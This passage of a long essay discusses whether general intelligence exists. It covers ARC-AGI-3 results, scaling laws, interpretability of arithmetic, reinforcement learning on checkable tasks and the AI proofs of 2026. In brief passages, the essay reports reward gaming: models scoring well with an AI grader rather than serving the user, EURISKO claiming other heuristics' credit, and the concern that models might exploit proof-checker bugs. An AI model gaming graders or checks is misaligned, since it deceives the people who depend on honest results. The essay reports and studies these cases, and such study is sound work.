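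ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on both setups, at six reasoning settings. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. Extra reasoning made little difference on the adapted setup, which let Astra keep its earlier work, and scores stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent even with the reasoning setting at "none".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* sums up the sceptical reading as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score." Someone who agrees with Chollet's 2017 essay could take this as evidence that intelligence depends on its situation. But the adapted setup contains no information about the games. Its two settings can be described in one sentence, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. The model played badly when it lost its reasoning after every move, as a person would.

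Chollet reasonably answers that a general system shouldn't need anyone's help with a new task. According to The Decoder, he argued when ARC-AGI-3 came out that ordinary people solve the games without special preparation, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should too. The standard setup lets a model write notes for itself, and a capable model should learn to write good ones. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to pass under those conditions. Fable's 79 per cent suggests that models are getting closer, so the gap is weak evidence for a lasting limit.

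It is harder to find out how much the models had practised. The Decoder reported that laboratories were tuning their systems to the logic of the ARC puzzles. Chollet predicted in February 2026 that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise fast if large laboratories targeted it, in a post that a commenter reproduces in intenex's Hacker News thread. He expected the test to last about a year, but Astra reached 99.9 per cent within six months of the release.

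Under Chollet's definition, practice on similar games counts as experience and should lower the intelligence score, but the test counts only the actions a player takes in the game itself. By that measure, Astra did better than people, using fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much Astra had practised on similar games beforehand. The test also ignores the lifetime of experience that the human testers brought to it.

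Cost also matters under Yudkowsky's definition, which divides ability by resources. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts.

### One model that builds narrow tools

How Astra played is more direct evidence about the compact and ensemble views than its score. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to happen in what order. In another setup that let it run code, it built new tools for every game. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

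This closely resembles the agent that a commenter on DragonGod's post proposed, which builds special-purpose processes as it needs them. One model made all the tools for games that were new to it, and no programmer had written a combat or patrol module in advance, although the finished tools, taken alone, look like an ensemble.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, saw this as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks and better results where answers can be checked. ARC Prize agrees that its games are limited in this way, since they have fixed rules and definite goals. It does not regard Astra as AGI, but it acknowledges that people have lost the advantage in action efficiency that it had expected them to keep.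 Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation, where there is no level to complete.

*GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that Chollet now says progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, and that he has brought forward his forecast for AGI. His view of what AGI would look like has also changed a great deal since the 2017 essay. Summify, a site that condenses recorded interviews, reports his suggestion that AGI might be a program of under 10,000 lines working on a large base of knowledge. At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines take up about 400 kilobytes, a thirtieth of what Chapman's ten-kilogram book could hold. Chollet's suggestion is a forecast and not a result, but it favours a short learning rule with a large amount of learned content.

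### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the older version of Chollet's claim when he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play. LeCun also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

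Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns. But he described brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and Hassabis thinks a general system could similarly learn anything computable if it also had enough data.

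Taken literally, that goes too far, since Legg proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns. Being able to carry out any computation is also not enough for intelligence. A programmable calculator with enough extra memory could do it, but someone would still have to find the right program.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, respond to Hassabis with a counting argument. There are so many possible functions that a brain with finite memory can represent only a vanishing fraction of them. They don't give any numbers, but a small example illustrates the scale. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores ten bits, for a total of 10¹⁵ bits. There are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 8 × 8 dots. Storing an arbitrary rule that sorts them into two groups takes one bit per picture, or about 18,000 times the brain's capacity.

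The count is correct, but the argument based on it has the same weakness as Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem. Nearly all of those rules are random lists that nobody would want to learn, and no computer could store most of them either. If failing to represent them makes people specialised, then everything finite is specialised, and calling people specialised doesn't distinguish them from octopuses or thermostats.

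Chess is a better argument that human intelligence is specialised, because its rules are short and a machine can play it far better than we do. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Yudkowsky used the same evolutionary argument against Hanson. People also built the machines that beat Carlsen, so the limits on what they can do in their heads didn't stop them from finding a way to play better chess.

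One weakness doesn't rule out general intelligence either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI can have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at some tasks that look obvious to us. Likewise, people's inability to search a million chess positions shouldn't count against their general intelligence. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* treats intelligence as a useful bundle of correlations, like strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother because he would win at most tests of strength, which doesn't require strength to have a single essence. If so, "general intelligence" can be meaningful even if the ability behind it has many parts.

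### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv propose replacing AGI as the aim of AI research with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Progress is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. They consider this definition closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

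They argue for specialisation because resources are limited, and a system that spreads its energy over many tasks has less for each. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, made dramatic progress by working only on the shapes of proteins. They therefore conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to different AI systems.

This assumes that the tasks have little in common. Suppose each of a thousand tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, and 9 of those units go into groundwork that all the tasks share. A thousand separate specialists would need 10,000 units in total, while one system that did the groundwork once would need 1,009. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also hurt, because tasks compete for the same parts of a network. The compact view and the ensemble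 view disagree about how much real tasks share, which is an empirical question.

They also cite large networks that send different inputs to different specialised parts, as evidence that specialisation works. It does work in the finished network, but a single training procedure shapes all the parts and the mechanism that chooses among them. Such networks are therefore also an example of one learning rule producing many specialists.

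In a further, more important concession, Goldfeder and colleagues accept the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. They expect that builders of protein-folding systems will need to know less and less about proteins, although the systems will still benefit from specialising in them. That benefit concerns what a system is trained on, and it is compatible with a short learning rule that is the same for every subject.

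They nevertheless doubt that any single design will be enough. They argue that the brain is a system of systems, and that fast adaptation probably needs a variety of models. They are especially doubtful about systems that produce text one piece at a time, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never is. But this calculation assumes that a system can't notice and repair its mistakes, which Astra's checking program did in the maze game.

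A system that quickly learns any important task would still be general in the ordinary sense, just as an all-terrain vehicle doesn't have to drive along the sea bed. General intelligence, as Yudkowsky defines it, requires efficiency across many domains, not success in every conceivable one. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that a misleading word can lead a whole field to pursue the wrong goal, such as imitating people. That may be a good reason to rename general intelligence, but it isn't evidence that the ability doesn't exist.

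The definition of SAI also doesn't specify whether one procedure does all the adapting. A single short rule could meet it by learning to specialise in proteins one week and laundry the next, but so could a large collection of separately designed learners, or a system between these extremes. Measuring how fast a system adapts wouldn't distinguish these cases, although testing it on a kind of task its designers had not thought of might help.

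Goldfeder and colleagues limit the definition to tasks that have "utility", to exclude endless useless ones, but they don't define utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates and leave the choice to others, because they think it makes little difference to their argument. That is probably true for folding laundry, but the choice matters for research. People often can't tell which research tasks were important until long after someone has done them, and a system can't adapt quickly to a standard that nobody can yet apply.

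## Large language models, with short training code and a large learned content

The systems with the highest ARC scores are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text. Developers have published the code, size and much of the training recipe for some of these models, so researchers can compare the length of the learning rule with the amount of learned content.

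### What is short and what is long

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The usual design, the transformer, passes these lists through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position collect information from earlier positions, so that "it" can pick up the noun it refers to, and a further step transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, to reduce the loss

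L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 1/100 adds 4.6. The same logarithmic score rewards weather forecasters for reporting their probabilities honestly. After each batch of text, the program calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

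nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does this in about 600 lines of Python and can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. At 40 characters a line, that is 24 kilobytes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, over 30 million times as much as Karpathy's program. A company's own code is far longer, because it has to spread the work over thousands of chips and filter the data, and even nanoGPT relies on large libraries for its arithmetic. But very little of that code is about grammar, chemistry or chess.

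The inequality for the translation program applies here too:

K(weights) ≤ K(training code) + K(training text) + a small overhead.

A short rule can therefore produce a very complex system, and Legg's theorem implies that any sufficiently powerful predictor must be very complex. Unlike the dictionary, though, the model is much smaller than its training text. Fifteen trillion tokens of English take up roughly 60 terabytes, about 75 times the size of Llama's weights, so the model can't just store the text. It has to keep whatever helps most with prediction, which could be a few general methods or a huge number of special cases.

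### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

The argument for keeping knowledge out of the code is mainly historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs and have not learned from the results. The built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off and a simpler method that uses more computation does better. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. In chess, a program that relied on deep search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, while many researchers were still trying to make programs understand the game as people do.

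Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a hand-built trick that makes a program ten times as efficient saves less than seven years of waiting. His conclusion also requires built-in knowledge to become a hindrance eventually, because a trick that still gave a tenfold advantage on faster computers would be worth keeping. He says it does, because it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. KataGo is a partial counterexample, since its developer added Go knowledge to AlphaZero's method and greatly reduced the computation it needed.

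Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that programmers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity. So he expects a short learning rule and a vast amount of learned content.

Each of the winning programs in his essay did one kind of job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were more general. GPT-2, a simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power, beat many specialised programs without any extra training for their tasks, and a year later GPT-3 did substantially better just by being bigger. He admitted that GPT-3 still lost to the best specialised system on many individual tasks.

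Sutton was unsure that language models follow his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote earlier that year with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes such systems. They would get their rewards from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, but someone would still have to decide which measurements matter. Brad DeLong's 2025 repost of Sutton's essay raises the possibility that search and learning will keep outperforming other methods only within some range of problems, whose limits nobody has identified.

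### Two readings of the same scaling curves

Language models improve in a regular way as they grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss with

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Multiplying the number of weights by ten cuts the middle term by slightly more than half. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became.

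Oldenburg and colleagues use such curves to show how two researchers can disagree about the same data. An intelligence realist sees one smooth curve and steady gains on many kinds of task, and infers that the models are converging on a universal process. Their example of the realist view is a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence and treated its weaknesses as missing components. A pluralist sees a system that has picked up enough statistical patterns to do well on the tests people happened to choose. For the pluralist view, they cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warned in 2021 against treating each narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb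 a tree was making progress towards the moon.

A smooth curve can't settle this, because a heap of narrow skills would produce one too. Michaud and colleagues showed how in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Suppose prediction depends on a huge number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that the k-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. Its remaining errors come from all the rarer skills, and their frequencies add up to roughly

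Σ{k > n} 1/k^(1+α) ≈ n^(−α)/α

With α = 0.34, each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the error by slightly more than half. The regularity in this model comes from how often each skill is needed, with no underlying general ability.

The realists' other evidence was that some abilities, such as arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Pluralists answer that the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to earn any credit. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 95 per cent per digit it scores about 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. The larger model still gets more sums right, so the scoring could explain why the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but not why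 it improved.

High scores on human tests are also weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody should infer human-level general intelligence from this. Even if people who solve such puzzles well tend to have other abilities, the same may not be true of machines.

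Pluralists ask whether a model that prints correct sums is doing arithmetic or only matching patterns that people later label as arithmetic. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside the network.

### General circuits and collections of heuristics

The clearest example of a network that learned a general method is a very small transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on about 30 per cent of them. It soon memorised those and failed on the others. After many more passes through the same examples, it could do almost all the sums left out of its training.

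The network had learned to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The network represented each number by the sine and cosine of such angles and combined them with the school formula

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

The network did this at five different speeds of rotation and picked the answer that best matched all five results. When the researchers removed these five signals, the network could no longer add well, and when they removed the other signals, it did slightly better. Training penalised large weights, as AlphaGo Zero's loss does, and this penalty favours the rotation method over a memorised table.

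Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* takes nearly the opposite view, describing a language model as a store of millions of small text-processing programs that the model can look up and blend but cannot replace with new ones. For example, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but never perfect, which the book attributes to the network interpolating between examples it has seen. The clock experiment shows that transformers can learn more than interpolation. However, its sums use a fixed set of 113 numbers, which makes them easier than sums of any length because they never require a carry from one column to the next.

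Evidence from real language models fits Chollet's description better. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, produce the answers to short sums. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a crude rule. One might respond when the first number lies in a certain range, and another when the result would leave a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule somewhat more likely, and together they usually make the correct answer the most likely. The researchers concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised table.

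In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark described a general method in some of the same models. They found that the models place numbers on a helix, a spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by rotating it, much as the small network does.

The two descriptions can evidently both fit one model. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. The last-digit path uses addition modulo 10, a general method that works for every pair of numbers. The estimate relies on many overlapping ranges, which look like heuristics. The same learning rule produced both paths.

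Generalising from sums to everything a model does would be rash. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. It also discusses an essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that networks may be more orderly than they look. A neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars, which had seemed an arbitrary pairing. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both contain. If researchers find many such cases, some apparent collections of special cases will turn out to be simpler rules that people had misread. Christopher Potts, who studies language at Stanford University, regards Cammarata's argument as little more than a hunch.

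### Learning from answers that a program can check

Recent models have a further stage of training in which they learn from their own attempts. It works best on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that come with tests:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checking program gives each one a reward r, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
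3. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

In a widely used version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must not be too hard. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The rule adds only a few lines to the training code.

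In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of mathematics training on a model's other abilities depended on the learning rule. They first compared more than 20 publicly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas, such as answering science questions, planning and following instructions. They then trained the same 14-billion-weight model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. The version that learned from its own checked attempts also improved in other areas, as a defender of general learning principles would expect, but the version that imitated worked solutions often got worse in them.

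Whether training in one field improves a model's performance in another also depends on what the model has already learned. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other fields. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly needed training on that kind of problem. The researchers attribute this difference to the text used for initial training, in which mathematics, programming and science are common and the other three are rare.

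Part of the gain seems to come from drawing out existing knowledge. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family using random rewards. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have made the model use a way of working that it had already learned in its earlier training. Random rewards didn't work on several other families of models. Transfer between fields may therefore show that a model's learned content is broad, and it is weaker evidence that the model has acquired a new general skill.

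The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may transfer more.

### What all the training environments are for

AI companies now commission many training environments, such as imitation websites, spreadsheets and office systems, each with its own tasks and checks. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, argued in a December 2025 essay that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that general intelligence is near. People don't practice with every program they might use before they start a job. If models could learn as people do, companies would not need to prepare them for each program separately. Chollet's textbook similarly criticizes the earlier practice of employing people to review models' failures and write better answers. It puts the number doing this full-time at more than 25,000 and compares the work to whack-a-mole.

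On this argument, the specialised parts that the ensemble view predicts still exist, but people now supply them as training material instead of code. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves, mostly to places that researchers don't measure, and does not shrink.

The reply is that environments supply experience, and a short learning rule may need a great deal of it. The same formula for A applies in a spreadsheet and on a website. The history of language models also gives some reason to expect that practice in varied environments will help models act in new ones. The first GPT learned from a collection of books and needed further training for each task. GPT-2 learned from millions of web pages on many subjects and could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for.

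That reply defends the claim that the rule is short, but not that it is efficient. A learner that needs thousands of practice runs to learn what a person learns in a morning rates poorly by both Chollet's measure and Yudkowsky's definition. The useful test is how well a model performs in an environment unlike any it has practised in, and whether it needs less practice in each new environment as it gains experience of others. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for the reply, although outsiders can't tell how much similar practice it had.

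### Tasks that no program can mark

All this training needs a success criterion that a program can apply. Where one exists, models now achieve very strong results, such as the AI proofs of 2026. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem.

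Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes tasks requiring judgement that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, added to its tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

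There is also a gap on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models should manage according to benchmarks with the length OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and besides being hard to mark, real work is messier than benchmarks and depends on facts that nobody has written down.

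The *TASTE* test (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) isolates judgement better. A language model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and said how confident they were. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the experts strongly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

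The test has only 92 pairs. Sixty per cent is about 55 of them, and someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 25. The models' shortfall against people is more certain than any ranking among the models. Even after discussion and the removal of doubtful cases, researchers would disagree with the official answer on nearly a quarter of the pairs. The test provides no answers for proposals on which experts disagree more.

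Models do not lag in every kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they design experiments for a given research problem. The model decides what to try and interprets the results, and a separate program, the same for every model, does the coding. The score is based on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert. Across eight tasks and 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert, a multiplier of 2.3, although with so few tasks the true figure could be between 1.15 and 4.37.

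By this measure, leading models have doubled their ability every three months since December 2025, but by their final scores on the same tasks, they have doubled it only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both figures can be right. If a score rises by 10 points each time the computing doubles, a 20-point lead is equivalent to four times the computing and a 30-point lead to eight times. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay, argues more generally that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. That makes it hard to tell whether the gap with open-ended tasks is widening or only appears to be.

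TASTE and TasteVal seem to differ in who chooses the problem. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test is harsh because an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss, but the result suggests that knowing a field's past papers is not enough for a model to predict what the field will do next.

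One remedy is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. The success criterion then becomes learned content too. But the first model may learn to score well with the second instead of giving answers people prefer. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and surprisingly bad at working out what its user wanted. EURISKO had the same problem when one of its heuristics got a high rating by being credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

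Another remedy is to turn more research into tasks with a number to improve. frmsaul (2026) recommends this for AI safety in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, but accepts that people will still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. A program can check thousands of proofs in an hour, but a research community may take ten years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and its standards may have changed by then.

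## The AI proofs of 2026 and the questions people had already posed

In 2026, AI systems settled problems in geometry, number theory, quantum computing and the theory of algorithms, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. People had posed these problems, so the results are better evidence about AI's ability to find answers than about its ability to find questions.

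### Points at distance one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a longer distance within it. Since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², every point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1 and gives about 6n pairs. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in four ways, and the same method gives about 16n.

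Using more primes produces more pairs but requires a much larger grid. In the long run, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can avoid this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. OpenAI (2026) adds that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

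The new construction treats each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In a system of size f, there are roughly Aᶠ points and each has roughly Bᶠ partners, where A and B stay the same as f grows. With n = Aᶠ,

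pairs ≈ ½ · Aᶠ · Bᶠ = ½ · n^(1 + log B/log A)

If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1 no matter how large n became. The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of number systems in which B stays above 1, and a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides one. The construction starts with points in a space of many dimensions and places them in the plane by keeping only one complex coordinate of each.

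Nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had missed the idea. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with a single larger one, but every choice gives exactly Erdős's result again, and nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample, but found number systems of growing size "a very scary dynamic".

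### How much help the model had

The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used another AI tool to improve the explanation. Outside experts checked the argument by hand. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line translation of the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation assumes two published theorems.

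Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different company's model, found much the same route. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), it reached the central plan of the proof without internet access after 15 rounds of exploration, using software that carried partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's model was unusually suited to this problem.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring how hard the proof was by its "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint takes k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because someone without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. A 20-bit hint is one of about a million possibilities, too many for a person to follow up but perhaps not for a machine.

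For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", which takes one bit, or somewhat more because hardly anyone expected one to exist. A later hint would be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers, who says he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the full sequence of hints is fairly short and that a celebrated human proof about a related problem would need a longer one. His measure does not count what an expert already knows, which makes up most of the length.

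### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than 4 × 10²⁰, so about its first 17 digits are correct. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

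Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. In his letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the right analogous situation. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

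The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". No referee could have checked it by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers confirmed the proof within about a day:

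1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Lean's standard library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The last step mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Joachim Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says he has never seen an AI agent try to cheat this way unless someone asked it to.

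A successful check covers only the Lean code, not any written proof published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof that a smooth flow can break down, and the paper shows that the two don't correspond. The Riemann proof has no written version, so this mismatch can't arise.

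### Results in other fields

Computer scientists also got answers to several old questions. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and Lean has checked the exponent.

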